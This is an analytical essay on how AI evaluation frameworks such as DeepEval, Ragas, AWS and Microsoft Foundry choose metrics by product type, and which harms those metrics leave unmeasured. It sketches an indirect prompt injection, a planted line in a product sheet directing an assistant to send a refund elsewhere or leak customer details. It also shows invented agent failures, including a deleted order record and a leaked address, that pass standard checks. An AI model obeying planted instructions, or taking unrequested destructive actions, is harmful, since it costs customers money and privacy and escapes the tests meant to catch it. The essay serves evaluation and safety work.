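# Harms left unmeasured when AI test suites are organized by product category

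## How AI products are sorted for testing, and four ways a harm can go unmeasured

Large language models are programs that produce text in response to text. With extra code, they can also search documents, hold long conversations and operate other software, and companies sell products of all these kinds. Before releasing a product, and often after each change, a developer runs it on a set of prepared inputs and scores the results. This is called evaluation, or "evals". Developers can seldom test a language model by checking for one exact right answer, as they can with ordinary software, because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs and many different outputs can be acceptable.

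No team scores everything, so the common advice is to choose scores by type of product, with one set for systems that answer from documents, another for chatbots, and another for agents, which act through tools such as email or a database. A team cannot delay a release because of a score it never computed, so this choice determines which harms it can learn about before its customers do.

### From a test case to a release decision

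A test case records one interaction with the system in a form that software can score. DeepEval's *Single-Turn Test Case*, a documentation page for an open-source testing library, presents it as a record with named fields. The `input` is the user's message, and the `actual_output` is the system's reply. `retrieval_context` holds the passages the system fetched from a document collection, and `tools_called` lists the software functions it used, with their inputs and outputs. In DeepEval's sample record, a shopper asks what happens if a pair of shoes doesn't fit, and the reply offers a 30-day refund. For conversations, Confident AI's *Test Cases, Goldens, and Datasets* describes a longer record that contains a list of turns.

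A metric is a rule that turns such a record into a score (some frameworks call it an evaluator, scorer or grader). In DeepEval's *Introduction to LLM Evaluation Metrics*, scores range from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 passes unless the developer sets another threshold. Some metrics are plain code that checks, for example, whether a reply contains the order number. Most of DeepEval's metrics use an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the record and written criteria and returns a verdict. LLM judges are faster and cheaper than human reviewers. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a guide from an earlier generation of models, says strong judges agree with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with one another. It also warns that judges favor longer answers and that the order of two candidate answers can change the verdict.

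The test cases and metrics together make up a test suite, which becomes a gate when the team connects it to the pipeline that builds and ships its software. DeepEval's *Unit Testing in CI/CD* describes a setup in which a metric below its threshold fails the build, and Langfuse's *Experiments in CI/CD* describes a similar one for a rival toolkit. For a system that answers questions over documents, OpenAI suggests at least 0.85 on context recall and more than 0.7 on context precision (both concern whether the system fetched the right passages), plus positive ratings for at least 70% of answers. A team can also record a metric's failures without blocking the build, as DeepEval's "flaky" setting does for noisy metrics.

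Tests of systems that act need a longer record. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory (the full sequence of messages and tool calls) from the final state (the condition of files, accounts and databases after the run). A flight-booking agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but a tester has to check the database to see whether the reservation exists. Anthropic also points out that a test of an agent always tests the model together with its scaffold, the code that calls the tools and passes text between steps.

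### Retrieval systems, chatbots and agents

A product category is the type that a developer assigns to a system when choosing its tests. Most testing advice concerns three categories: retrieval systems, chatbots and agents. *LLM Use Cases*, from Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, gives everyday examples of each. A retrieval system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents fetched for each question. For example, when a customer asks about a product, the system finds the relevant part of the documentation and answers from it. A chatbot mainly produces text in a conversation of many turns, as when a shop's assistant helps someone decide what to buy. In an agent, the model chooses and carries out actions. A travel planner, for example, draws up an itinerary and then books the rooms.

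Actual products often fit all three categories. Confident AI's examples of chatbots include a banking assistant that makes transactions, which would ordinarily count as acting through a tool. In a tutorial on testing "RAG agents", Microsoft (2025) recommended groundedness and relevance, which are retrieval metrics. Fin, a customer-service product whose maker was named Intercom until May 2026, searches a company's help articles, writes answers from them, and converses by chat, email and telephone. It can also check whether a return is eligible, issue the refund and confirm it with the customer, all without a human. Its maker says Fin resolves more than two million conversations a week.

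Combining the functions also changes the consequences of a mistake. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) observe that most existing benchmarks test retrieval or tool use separately, and they built a simulated bank that needs both. Its 698 documents contain the rules for acting on customers' accounts, and some of the tools appear only in those documents, so an agent that fails to find the right page cannot take the right action. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's policy and the card's transaction history require the agent to cancel it. An agent that missed the policy would leave a wrong entry in the bank's database, whereas a system that only answers questions would have given a wrong answer.

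The example from here on is an online shop's support assistant that reads the shop's policy documents, talks with customers and issues refunds. The assistant is invented, but its parts are standard in the testing literature. The retail portion of *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that deal with customers, has a written policy, a simulated customer and a database of orders. It scores both the final state of the database and the messages to the customer. OpenAI's guide describes a shop's support system growing from a program that labels incoming questions into a group of agents with a refund tool.

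A developer could reasonably file this assistant under any of the three categories, and a team can use tests from more than one. Anthropic's sample test for a refund request checks the tone of the reply, whether the reply is based on the policy the agent looked up, whether the agent verified the customer's identity and whether the refund went through. Anthropic uses the example to illustrate the range of graders, and says that tests of such agents typically rely on judges.

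### Where the categories came from

The oldest of the recommended sets dates from 2023, when developers were adopting RAG quickly but had poor ways to test it. Some measured perplexity, which is how well a model predicts a reference text, but this did not always show how well a system would work in use, and it requires probabilities that closed models such as GPT-4 did not expose. Others used question-answering datasets with short answers that looked little like real traffic. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, proposed three metrics that an LLM judge could compute without reference answers. Faithfulness measures whether the fetched passages support the claims in the answer, answer relevance whether the answer addresses the question, and context relevance whether the passages are free of irrelevant material. In a trial on questions drawn from 50 Wikipedia pages, the faithfulness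 metric matched human annotators' choice of answer 95% of the time.

The three metrics suit their purpose, which was to tune a pipeline and catch invented facts. That purpose did not include privacy, abusive text or actions. *ragR* (2026), a package for the R programming language, still scores retrieval systems on four metrics of the same family. New kinds of product got their own metrics, and Ragas' *List of available metrics* now has one heading for retrieval-augmented generation and another for agents and tool use. The categories seem to have accumulated as each new design brought its own quality problems and metrics, without anyone starting from a list of what could go wrong. OpenAI's guide gives an engineering reason for sorting tests this way. It advises developers to put tests wherever variable behavior enters a system, and agents add places that simpler designs lack, namely the choice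 of tool and, where several agents work together, the handoff from one to another.

### The selection rule

Confident AI advises developers to choose metrics by both the system's architecture and its use case, with two or three generic metrics for the architecture and one or two custom ones for the use case. It says anyone with more than five metrics should "double if not triple guess" the choice, because a long list dilutes attention.

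A little notation makes the consequences easier to see. Let $s$ be a system and $c(s)$ the category that its developer assigns to it. Let $L$ be the library of all metrics in the framework, and $M(c)$ the part of $L$ that the framework recommends for category $c$. The developer writes a set of test cases $T$, and running the system on a case $t$ produces a recorded run $r_t$. Each metric $m$ reads only certain fields of that run, $F(m)$, and has a threshold $\theta_m$. The system passes when

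$$m\big(r_t[F(m)]\big) \ge \theta_m \quad \text{for every } t \in T \text{ and every } m \in M(c(s)).$$

This simplification leaves out custom metrics, which a careful developer can use to test for any harm. It also doesn't fully match some guidance. Microsoft, for example, advises adding evaluators for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content to every application, so $M(c)$ would include those metrics for every $c$.

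Nothing in the pass condition refers to harm. For a particular harm to affect the result, the library has to contain a metric for it, the category's set has to include that metric, the fields that the metric reads have to hold evidence of the harm, and at least one test case has to make the harm happen. Each requirement can fail, which gives four gaps:

- *Missing metric*: no metric in $L$ addresses the harm. The assistant turns down refund requests more often when customers write in a regional dialect, and the framework has no metric that compares decisions between groups of customers.
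- *Unselected metric*: $L$ contains a suitable metric but $M(c(s))$ does not. The assistant reveals another customer's address, and the privacy metric is switched off because the team followed the recommendations for retrieval systems.
- *Blind metric*: a metric meant for the harm runs, but $F(m)$ holds no trace of it. The assistant refunds the wrong order, and the metric for task success reads only the closing message, which confirms the refund politely.
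- *Untriggered harm*: a suitable metric runs on the right data, but the harm occurs in no $r_t$. The assistant starts promising refunds against the shop's policy after a dozen angry messages, and no test conversation lasts longer than four.

Sorting by product type explains some of these gaps better than others. It leads directly to unselected metrics. A missing metric is the framework's omission and would be missing under any sorting. The other two gaps have several causes, but the category contributes by suggesting what developers should record and try. DeepEval, for instance, advises scoping its retrieval metrics to the retrieval pipeline, where the data are the question, the fetched passages and the answer. Checking the assistant's choice of tools requires a record that also includes the tool calls. DeepEval's documentation acknowledges both of these gaps. It warns that a reply claiming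 an action doesn't prove the action happened, and it describes an automated suite as testing "the cases you expected".

A team can close one gap and still have another. If it turns on a metric for wrongful refunds but applies that metric only to the assistant's replies, it will still miss any wrongful refund the replies don't reveal. Tests can also miss a harm by chance, because the system's behavior varies from run to run. If a harm occurs in 2% of runs on a given test case, a single run will miss it 98% of the time, and even a set of 50 runs will miss it about 36% of the time. If a judge sees evidence of a harm but scores it wrongly, the team has measured the harm badly rather than left it unmeasured.

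### Seven kinds of harm

The harms fall into seven kinds. The table gives an example of each from the support assistant, along with where testers would have to look to measure it.

| Harm | Instance in the support assistant | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | A reply insults a customer or encourages self-harm | The reply |
| False information | A reply promises 60 days for returns when the policy allows 30 | The reply and the policy document |
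| Privacy leak | The assistant sends one customer's address to another | The reply or a tool call, plus a record of whose data it is |
| Discrimination | Customers who write in a dialect get fewer refunds | A comparison across many runs |
| Harm that builds up over a conversation | The assistant agrees a little more with each message until it is feeding a customer's obsession with a courier | The whole conversation |
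| Destructive action | The assistant cancels the wrong order or deletes an account | The tool calls and the final state |
| Harm to people who are not users | The courier loses work over a complaint that the assistant made up and filed | The tool calls, or nowhere in the run |

The kinds of harm overlap. False information can set off a destructive action, and a leaked address may belong to someone who has never used the assistant. Content-safety metrics, which measure harmful text, need only the assistant's reply, so they are easy to apply to any product. Measuring most other kinds of harm requires more data from the run, and measuring discrimination usually requires more than one run.

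The table lists kinds of harm, so it omits indirect prompt injection, which can cause several of them. In this attack, a system reads and follows instructions hidden in a document, email or web page. Someone might plant a line in a supplier's product sheet telling any assistant that reads it to send a refund to a certain account, or to include the last customer's details in its next reply. The model receives the shop's instructions and the planted ones in the same stream of text and may act on either. Microsoft calls this an indirect attack and has an evaluator that checks whether a response followed the planted instructions. In the support assistant, the planted line would enter through the documents and the money would leave through the refund tool. A retrieval suite covers the documents but does not cover the refund tool.

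## What framework documentation tells developers to measure

A testing framework's documentation lists the available metrics and shows which ones the vendor suggests for a retrieval system, a chatbot or an agent. It is therefore good evidence of which metrics the framework lacks and which it offers but the vendor doesn't suggest for a given type of product. It is poor evidence of what developers actually measure, because it shows only defaults, and a team may ignore them, add its own tests or run none.

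Most of this documentation is undated, and vendors edit it without notice, so this section describes it as of late 2026. Some pages can be dated at least roughly. Amazon Web Services (AWS) published *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* in March 2026. Microsoft's *Agent evaluators* recommends gpt-5-mini, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as an LLM judge. Ragas's list of metrics for version 0.3.0 of its library is older than its current pages on agents but sorts metrics in much the same way.

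### The recommended sets

DeepEval and Ragas are open-source libraries. AWS sells testing as part of Amazon Bedrock, where customers run AI models, and Microsoft sells it as part of Foundry, a platform for building AI applications. All four vary their advice by type of system. DeepEval's maintainers suggest where unsure developers can start. Ragas' *Overview of Metrics* gives examples, and its *Agentic or Tool use* explains when to use each agent metric. AWS's *Build reliable AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations* names priorities for three kinds of agent, and Microsoft publishes short combinations of metrics.

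| Framework | Retrieval system | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEval | Answer relevancy, faithfulness | Conversation completeness | Task completion, then metrics for efficiency, planning or tool use as needed |
| Ragas | Answer accuracy, citation accuracy | Goal accuracy | Goal accuracy or a tool-call metric, depending on what the developer cares about |
| AWS | Correctness, faithfulness | Helpfulness, goal success rate, instruction following | Tool selection accuracy, tool parameter accuracy |
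| Microsoft | Retrieval, groundedness, relevance, content safety | Content safety (no separate set for chatbots) | Tool call accuracy, task adherence, intent resolution, content safety |

AWS treats all three types as agents, so this section uses its set for customer-service agents to represent chatbots. Microsoft's "groundedness" is roughly what the others call faithfulness. Intent resolution measures whether the agent understood what the user wanted, and task adherence measures whether it followed its instructions.

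Only Microsoft's sets contain a metric for harmful text. The other sets mostly measure whether the product works. Some of their metrics also help with safety, since faithfulness and correctness metrics help catch false information, and a metric for tool parameters should detect when an agent cancels the wrong order. None of their metrics is designed to detect a leaked address or an abusive reply.

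DeepEval is the clearest case of a library that offers safety metrics but omits them from its advice on choosing metrics. It has more than 50 metrics, including safety metrics for bias, toxicity, misuse, leaks of personal information, inappropriate advice and departures from an assigned role. The advice divides metrics into custom ones, which suit a particular use, and generic ones, which suit a type of system. The generic group consists of metrics for agents, conversations, voice products and retrieval. Toxicity isn't specific to any type of system, so the advice doesn't lead developers to the metric for it.

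DeepEval's maintainers set the same limit of five metrics as Confident AI. This makes the omission matter more, because the safety family alone has six. For mixed systems like the shop's support assistant, they advise combining metrics. Their starting suggestions for its three categories total four metrics (answer relevancy, faithfulness, conversation completeness and task completion), which exceeds the two or three places for system-specific metrics even without a safety metric. A privacy metric would have to take a place meant for custom metrics or replace one that they recommend by name.

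Other vendors also favor short lists. AWS suggests starting with three or four evaluators that match the agent's purpose and adding more as the team's understanding matures, although its service accepts up to ten in one configuration for monitoring live traffic. The Ragas developers prefer a few strong signals to many weak ones, and suggest that goal accuracy alone can indicate a conversational product's performance better than coherence or helpfulness can. They also recommend objective metrics, meaning those on which at least 80% of independent labels agree. This advice suits a team that wants to know whether a change improved its product, but it discourages the use of harm metrics, which seldom change between versions and often involve judgments on which people disagree.

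AWS's guidance is inconsistent about safety. In its general advice on good practice, AWS asks developers to score on several dimensions, rates the risk of not doing so as high, and lists safety among the things its thirteen built-in evaluators cover. But in the post that matches evaluators to kinds of agent, none of the three recommended groups contains a safety evaluator. Developers would probably add one if they read the general advice, but not if they went straight to the entry for customer-service agents.

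### Examples from medicine, sales and trading

Some of the products Confident AI uses to illustrate its advice carry high stakes. For a medical knowledge base that helps doctors find research and treatment guidelines, it recommends four metrics. Answer relevancy, faithfulness and contextual relevancy are standard for retrieval. The fourth, "Clinical Relevance", is a custom metric for how well the answer applies to clinical practice.

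Faithfulness is a valuable safety check here because an invented dose could injure a patient. It doesn't measure whether the guideline is out of date, and a faithful answer can still omit a warning further down the document. A strict reading of clinical relevance might cover both problems, depending on how the developer words the criteria. None of the four metrics covers the patient records a doctor might paste into a question.

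The sales chatbot, which helps customers find products and make purchases, is a more awkward example. Confident AI gives it metrics for contextual recall, role adherence (whether it kept to its helpful, customer-focused persona) and "Purchase Intent Support" (how well it guides customers toward a decision to buy).

All of these are reasonable things for a shop to want, but the set leaves out faithfulness. A chatbot could retrieve the right product page, stay friendly, and then contradict the page by telling a customer that a jacket is waterproof. Contextual recall would be high because the page was the right one, and Purchase Intent Support might even go up, since the false claim makes a sale more likely. The library has a faithfulness metric, which the same company recommends for the medical system, but the chatbot's only retrieval metric is contextual recall.

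For autonomous agents, Confident AI uses a travel planner as its example and recommends measuring tool correctness and task completion. It says it is focusing on execution "rather than travel-specific outcomes". Its list of autonomous agents also includes a trading bot that manages portfolios and executes trades. The company doesn't work through that example or claim that the two metrics would be enough for it, but a developer who looks up autonomous agents will find only those two. A trading bot could use the right functions and finish rebalancing a portfolio while taking on far more risk than its owner had agreed to.

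Confident AI covers seven kinds of product, including writing assistants, summarizers, database tools and code generators. Its 21 recommendations, counting repeats, include none of DeepEval's safety metrics. For code generators, it recommends measuring task completion, code correctness and code quality, but it doesn't recommend a separate check for security flaws.

The company also warns developers against copying the lists. It describes them as a possible starting point, says that it "made a lot of assumptions", and tells developers to adapt the metrics even when their product looks identical to the example. The warning is fair, and it rules out reading the examples as complete test plans, but it doesn't help developers work out what to add. A developer who has never considered that a sales chatbot might mislead customers won't think of it just because they were told to adapt the metrics.

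### Where the safety metrics are

A library can have a safety metric that few developers come across. AWS's *class BuiltinEvaluator*, a reference page for programmers, lists thirteen built-in evaluators, including harmfulness, which looks for harmful content in a response, and stereotyping, which looks for generalizations about individuals or groups. The page's sample code turns on helpfulness and correctness. One short sample is weak evidence of AWS's priorities, but a developer who copies it will monitor a live agent without either safety metric.

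AWS divides the record of an agent's work into three levels. A session is a whole conversation, a trace is one exchange within it, and a span is a single operation, such as a call to a tool. The harmfulness and stereotyping metrics both apply to traces. The built-in evaluator for whole sessions measures whether the user's goals were met, and the two for tool calls measure accuracy. AWS therefore has built-in metrics for harmful replies, but none for harm that accumulates over a session or harm done through a tool.

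According to AWS's *Third-party evaluators*, customers can run DeepEval's metrics for bias, toxicity and leaks of personal information inside AgentCore. AWS has no built-in privacy metric, so DeepEval's is the only ready-made check on whether the support assistant gives out a customer's address. The AWS console lists that metric in a section that is collapsed by default. AWS tests and benchmarks its own metrics but makes no claims about the quality of third-party ones.

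For retrieval systems, AWS has a separate service with two kinds of test. A retrieve-and-generate job scores the finished answer, and AWS's *Use metrics to understand RAG system performance* lists harmfulness, stereotyping and refusal among its metrics. A retrieve-only job scores the fetched passages, and its metrics are context relevance and context coverage. The lack of a harmful-text metric makes some sense, because no model has written anything yet. However, neither metric is designed to detect another customer's records or a planted instruction in the passages, so a team that wanted to catch such problems before they reached the model would need a custom metric.

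Ragas leaves more of the work of defining harm metrics to developers. Databricks' *RAGAS scorers*, a guide to using Ragas on the company's data platform, groups 30 scorers under headings such as retrieval, agents and text comparison. None of them refers to a particular safety harm. The closest is a general-purpose tool that applies whatever criterion the developer supplies. Ragas' *Aspect Critique* lists harmfulness and maliciousness as common criteria and includes sample code for building them. The harmfulness prompt asks the judge whether the submission could cause harm, but includes only the text of the response. The metric would work for an abusive reply but would usually miss a refund sent to the wrong account.

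The Ragas metrics for agents measure whether the agent stayed on permitted topics, called the expected tools and achieved the user's goal. Topic adherence is a limit on behavior, but a shop's assistant can stay on permitted topics and still harm someone. The project's examples, which developers can copy, are also organized by product type. Ragas offers one for retrieval systems and describes one for agents as coming soon.

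These similarities between frameworks are weaker evidence than they first appear, because a few libraries supply much of what the larger platforms offer. AWS hosts DeepEval's metrics, Databricks hosts Ragas', and DeepEval includes Ragas' metrics among its own. When several platforms omit the same harm, the omission may come from the libraries they use.

Microsoft, by contrast, advises developers to add content-safety metrics to every application, and also names content safety in its metric combinations for retrieval systems and agents. Developers who follow this guidance will therefore select a metric for harmful text in all three product categories. The guidance also shows that a vendor can include safety in the default set while still sorting metrics by product type.

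The four content-safety metrics, however, score only the severity of the language in a reply, so they do not measure privacy violations, unequal refunds or deleted accounts. The default setting is lenient even for harmful text. Microsoft uses a scale from 0 to 7 on which anything up to 3 passes, and its definitions for hate and unfairness assign a 2 or 3 to negative remarks about an individual that do not refer to a social group, so a reply that merely insulted a customer could pass. A team that has followed the advice to add safety metrics might also conclude that it has dealt with all of safety, though the documentation does not claim that these metrics are sufficient.

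### Metrics that run on only one type of system

Foundry has metrics for harms more serious than offensive language, but developers can run some of them only on certain types of system. Of the ten risk and safety evaluators whose scope Microsoft gives, seven work on both models and agents, including the four for content safety. The other three do not work on both, and they matter most for a system with access to private data and a refund tool.

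| Evaluator | Runs on | Data it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect attack | Models only | The user's question and the reply |
| Prohibited actions (preview) | Agents only | The question, the reply and the tool calls |
| Sensitive data leakage (preview) | Agents only | The question, the reply and the tool calls |

Instructions hidden in a document are most dangerous when the system can act on them. Microsoft's definition of an indirect attack covers commands that delete or modify data without authorization. An agent can carry out such commands, unlike a model that only writes text, but the scope table excludes agents.

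A retrieval system with no tools can also leak private data by quoting a confidential document in its answer, but the data leakage evaluator runs only on agents. The reason may be technical, since the evaluator requires a record of tool calls and a plain model has none. Even if so, the retrieval system is left without a metric for leaks.

Suppose the shop builds its support assistant in Foundry. It can test for prohibited actions and data leakage only if it registers the assistant as an agent, and it can use the evaluator for indirect attacks only if it tests the underlying model on its own. The team could do both, running the model on documents with planted instructions and then running the full agent on other cases. The first test would show whether the model's reply follows the planted instruction, but neither would directly measure whether such an instruction leads to a refund.

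The evaluator for prohibited actions might make up for some of this. It compares the agent's behavior with a policy that the developer has verified, so it could catch an injected refund that the policy forbids. But because issuing refunds is part of the assistant's job, the policy would have to rule out refunds to an account other than the one that paid, and a list of forbidden actions might not be that detailed. Microsoft also limits both agent-only evaluators to live agent targets, so a team can't apply them to a stored dataset of past conversations.

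The preview label adds a practical difficulty because Microsoft offers preview features without a service guarantee and advises against using them for production workloads. Task adherence and intent resolution, two of the three quality metrics in the recommended set for agents, are also in preview.

Microsoft also lists seven tools with limited support, including Azure AI Search, Bing Grounding, SharePoint Grounding and Web Search. If an agent's conversation includes a call to any of the seven, Microsoft advises developers to avoid five evaluators: tool call accuracy, tool input accuracy, tool output utilization, tool call success and groundedness.

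Under this restriction, a support assistant for a shop that keeps its policies in Azure AI Search could lose both groundedness, which is recommended for retrieval systems, and tool call accuracy, which is recommended for agents. The evaluators support the refund function because it is a user-defined tool. But the restriction depends on what the conversation contains, so a single search of the returns policy puts the whole conversation, including the refund, outside the recommendations. An assistant that checks the policy before issuing a refund, as it should, would trigger the restriction every time.

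The shop could still use the tool selection and task adherence evaluators, which are not among those to avoid, to check whether the assistant chose suitable tools and obeyed its instructions. It could also move its documents to File Search, which has full support. Both workarounds depend on the team having read the compatibility notes, and Microsoft's short list of recommended combinations does not repeat the restriction.

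### Seven harms in four frameworks

The next table shows how each of the four frameworks covers the seven kinds of harm. "Recommended" means the vendor's suggested set for a product category includes a metric for the harm. "Available" means a ready-made metric exists but the set leaves it out, and "absent" means the framework has no ready-made metric designed to measure the harm. Metrics for biased wording count toward harmful text, since discrimination here means unequal decisions.

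| Harm | DeepEval | Ragas | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | Available for all three categories | Available for all, if the developer writes the prompt | Available for all | Recommended for all |
| False information | Recommended for retrieval systems, available for the others | Recommended for retrieval systems, available for the others | Recommended for retrieval systems, available for the others | Recommended for retrieval systems, available for the others |
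| Privacy leak | Available for all | Absent | Available through AgentCore, absent from the separate retrieval service | Available for agents, absent for the others |
| Discrimination | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Harm that builds up over a conversation | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Destructive action | Tool errors only, recommended for agents | Tool errors only, recommended for agents | Tool errors recommended for agents, broken instructions for chatbots | Tool errors and broken instructions recommended for agents, prohibited actions available for agents |
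| Harm to people who are not users | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The row for destructive actions required the most judgment. Metrics for tool use don't measure harm, but they may register a harmful action as a mistake, so marking them absent would be unfair to the vendors. Microsoft's task adherence metric goes further because its definition includes rules and policy constraints. If the assistant's instructions forbid canceling an order without the customer's consent, the metric should fail a run in which the assistant does so. This protection depends on the instructions forbidding the harmful action.

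Product category makes the clearest difference for false information. Every framework recommends a metric for false information in retrieval systems but leaves it out of the basic set for chatbots and agents. A support assistant can misstate the returns policy however it is classified. A developer who classifies it as a chatbot or agent misses the metric only because of that classification, since every library includes it.

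The three rows of absences represent metrics that are missing from every category. Some existing metrics might detect parts of these harms. For example, a privacy metric could flag a courier's telephone number in a reply, and a content-safety metric might flag a conversation once it had become openly threatening.

### The reply that red teaming covers safety

Vendors could reasonably reply that these metrics are meant to measure quality, and that safety should be tested by red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. Their documentation supports this division. DeepEval's maintainers send developers elsewhere for "full LLM red teaming", which simulates attacks on an application and scores the results for each type of vulnerability. Foundry has an AI Red Teaming Agent that runs automated scans. All four frameworks also let developers write custom metrics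 for whatever the standard ones omit.

There is a good argument for keeping red teaming separate from ordinary testing. Ordinary test cases rarely provoke serious harm, so adding a toxicity metric to 40 polite questions about shoes will produce 40 passes and very little information. Red teaming supplies the hostile inputs that such a suite lacks. A team may also want different people to do the red teaming, on a different schedule, because a search for weaknesses has no natural pass mark.

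The division only works if developers know about both halves. DeepEval's documentation mentions red teaming where it describes the safety metrics, but its advice on choosing metrics mentions neither red teaming nor safety metrics. AWS tells teams to add the adversarial scenarios they encounter to their test data. That is useful once a scenario has occurred, but a team that waits to encounter an attack may do so in production. Microsoft's approach further weakens the case for the division, because Microsoft recommends content-safety metrics for every application and also offers a red-teaming tool.

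Red teaming also needs a way to detect successful attacks. Microsoft describes its AI Red Teaming Agent as using the same safety evaluators that developers can run on their own data. The tool can help with untriggered harms by supplying attacks, but a harm that none of those evaluators measures would stay unmeasured unless the tool adds some scoring of its own. Against the support assistant, a scan might produce many attempts to obtain an improper refund, and the result would depend on whether the evaluator for prohibited actions flagged the refunds as improper. The scope table alone does not show that the tool fills the gap for indirect attacks on agents.

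Many of the seven harms involve no attacker. For example, an assistant may cancel the wrong order when a customer asks for a refund, or refuse a request because it is written in dialect. Simulated attacks could find some of these failures by accident, but they are an indirect way to look for mistakes that happen during normal use.

Custom metrics are the stronger part of the reply, because a developer can write them to detect any harm that leaves evidence in the record. AWS gives the most practical guidance. It lets customers write evaluators in ordinary code and suggests doing so for business rules that need exact interpretation, such as tiered discounts. The shop could write a function that checks each refund against the price paid, the account that paid it and the 30-day limit, if the agent's trace records those details. This would catch wrongful refunds more reliably than an LLM judge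 asked a general question about harm.

The developer still has to think of the harm first, and vendors' examples of custom metrics mostly concern quality. DeepEval's maintainers suggest helpfulness for a medical chatbot and correct formatting for a summarizer. Confident AI's examples include brand voice and conciseness. AWS's examples also include brand voice, but they come closest to addressing harm, with compliance checks in healthcare and financial services. DeepEval's limit would allow the shop one or two custom metrics, and a check on refunds would be one of them. The three harms with no ready-made metric in any framework would need at least three more.

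Discrimination, one of those three, doesn't fit a custom metric very well because it shows only when runs are compared. An AWS evaluator works on a tool call, an exchange or a session, and even a session is only one conversation. The shop would have to run matched requests in dialect and in standard language, collect the decisions from all the sessions and compare the refund rates itself.

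## What the standard metrics compute, and harmful runs that pass them

A team can choose a sensible metric, apply it to every test case and still pass a harmful run. Most standard metrics compute a fraction from the record, such as the share of claims that the documents support, and a harm that changes neither the numerator nor the denominator doesn't affect the score. Six metrics are typical of the three product categories: faithfulness and answer relevancy for retrieval systems, task completion and tool correctness for agents, and role adherence and knowledge retention for chatbots.

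### How the six metrics work

The table gives the definitions from DeepEval and its parent company, Confident AI.

| Metric | Data it needs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | User's message, reply, fetched passages | Truthful claims ÷ all claims in the reply |
| Answer relevancy | User's message, reply | Relevant statements ÷ all statements in the reply |
| Task completion | Trace of the run | A judge's rating of how well the outcome matches the task |
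| Tool correctness | User's message, reply, tools called, tools expected | Correctly used tools ÷ all tools called |
| Role adherence | Turns of the conversation, description of the role | Assistant turns in role ÷ all assistant turns |
| Knowledge retention | Turns of the conversation | Assistant turns that forget nothing ÷ all assistant turns |

For DeepEval's *Faithfulness*, an LLM judge lists the claims in the reply and decides which are truthful, meaning that they don't contradict the fetched passages. Ragas' *Faithfulness* is stricter, because the judge must be able to infer each claim from the passages. If the support assistant adds that the shop will collect returns by bicycle, and the passages don't mention collection, the claim passes DeepEval's definition but fails Ragas'. DeepEval's documentation is inconsistent, since its FAQ treats unsupported claims as unfaithful too.

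DeepEval's *Answer Relevancy* metric doesn't check answers against the retrieved passages, so an invented answer can get full marks if it is on topic. DeepEval's maintainers point this out and advise pairing the metric with a faithfulness metric.

In DeepEval's *Task Completion* metric, a model works out the task and the outcome from the trace, and a judge rates how well they match. The developer can also state the task. In one optional mode, a model called Jev, which outputs probabilities instead of text, answers three fixed questions about the run: whether the agent fully accomplished the user's task, whether the outcome is what the user asked for, and how complete it is. These questions don't cover anything else the agent did.

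DeepEval's *Tool Correctness* compares the tools an agent called with those the developer expected, mostly using plain code. By default it compares only their names. If a customer asks for a refund on order 1182 and the agent refunds order 1128, the score is 1/1 unless the developer has set the metric to compare inputs too. In a separate DeepEval metric, argument correctness, a judge decides whether the inputs fit the request.

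The two chatbot metrics go through the conversation turn by turn. For role adherence, Confident AI has a judge compare each assistant turn with a description of the chatbot's role. DeepEval's example of a violation is a support bot that starts giving legal advice. DeepEval's *Knowledge Retention* metric collects facts the user has supplied and checks whether later turns show that the assistant has forgotten them, for instance by asking for the order number again.

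Five of the six scores are proportions, so a single serious failure can lower them only slightly. If the assistant insults a customer once in twenty turns and stays in role for the other nineteen, role adherence is 0.95. If one claim in five is false, faithfulness is 0.8, whether the false claim is about a shoelace color or a refund deadline. DeepEval's strict mode avoids this problem by giving 0 to any less-than-perfect result, but developers have to turn it on.

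### A reply that gives out another customer's address

This example and the two after it are inventions, and their scores come from applying the published definitions by hand.

A customer asks the support assistant whether she can return trail shoes that she has worn outdoors once. Among the policy documents is a note that a staff member wrote about an earlier return, and the assistant fetches it. The reply makes five claims:

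1. The shop has accepted a return of trail shoes worn once outdoors.
2. That customer sent them back within 30 days.
3. The shop gave a full refund.
4. It supplied a prepaid label.
5. It posted the label to Ms. Lind at 14 Harbor Street.

The note supports every claim, so faithfulness is 5/5 under both DeepEval's and Ragas' definitions. A judge would probably count the address as irrelevant to the question, which would make answer relevancy 4/5. That passes both DeepEval's default threshold of 0.5 and the 0.7 in its sample code. The address lowers the score only because it is irrelevant, and a remark about the weather would have lowered it by the same amount.

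Small changes to the reply show that faithfulness has little to do with privacy. If the assistant leaves out the address, the score is 4/4, the same as before. If it gets the house number wrong and writes 41 Harbor Street, the claim contradicts the note and the score falls to 4/5. The wrong address does less harm to Ms. Lind than the real one, but it gets a lower score.

Whether the reply is a leak depends on who is asking and whose address it is, but the calculation uses neither fact. A metric with more context can have the same problem. *Evaluation Criteria*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), describes a hallucination check that also uses the developer's instructions and the results of tool calls. It labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory, disputed or not applicable, and the sentence with the address would count as supported.

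DeepEval's metric for leaks of personal information might well have flagged this reply if the team had turned it on. It would be less reliable on the shop's other traffic, because the assistant has to repeat customers' own addresses to confirm deliveries. A metric that checks only the reply can't distinguish the customer's own address from someone else's.

### A refund with a deleted record

Another customer asks for a refund on order 1182. The agent calls `issue_refund` and then `delete_order` on that order, and replies that the refund is on its way. The reply is true and polite, but the shop has lost the record it needs for its accounts, and the customer has lost the proof of purchase for a warranty claim.

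The developer's expected list contains one call, `issue_refund`. Under DeepEval's current definition, one of the two calls is correct, so tool correctness is 1/2. That just meets the default threshold, so the run passes.

Other tools give different results for the same two calls. LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* describes four ways to compare an agent's calls with a reference list, and Microsoft and ADK each offer three. Google Cloud's *Class ExtraToolCallBehavior (0.3.0)* documents a setting for this situation that fails the evaluation by default.

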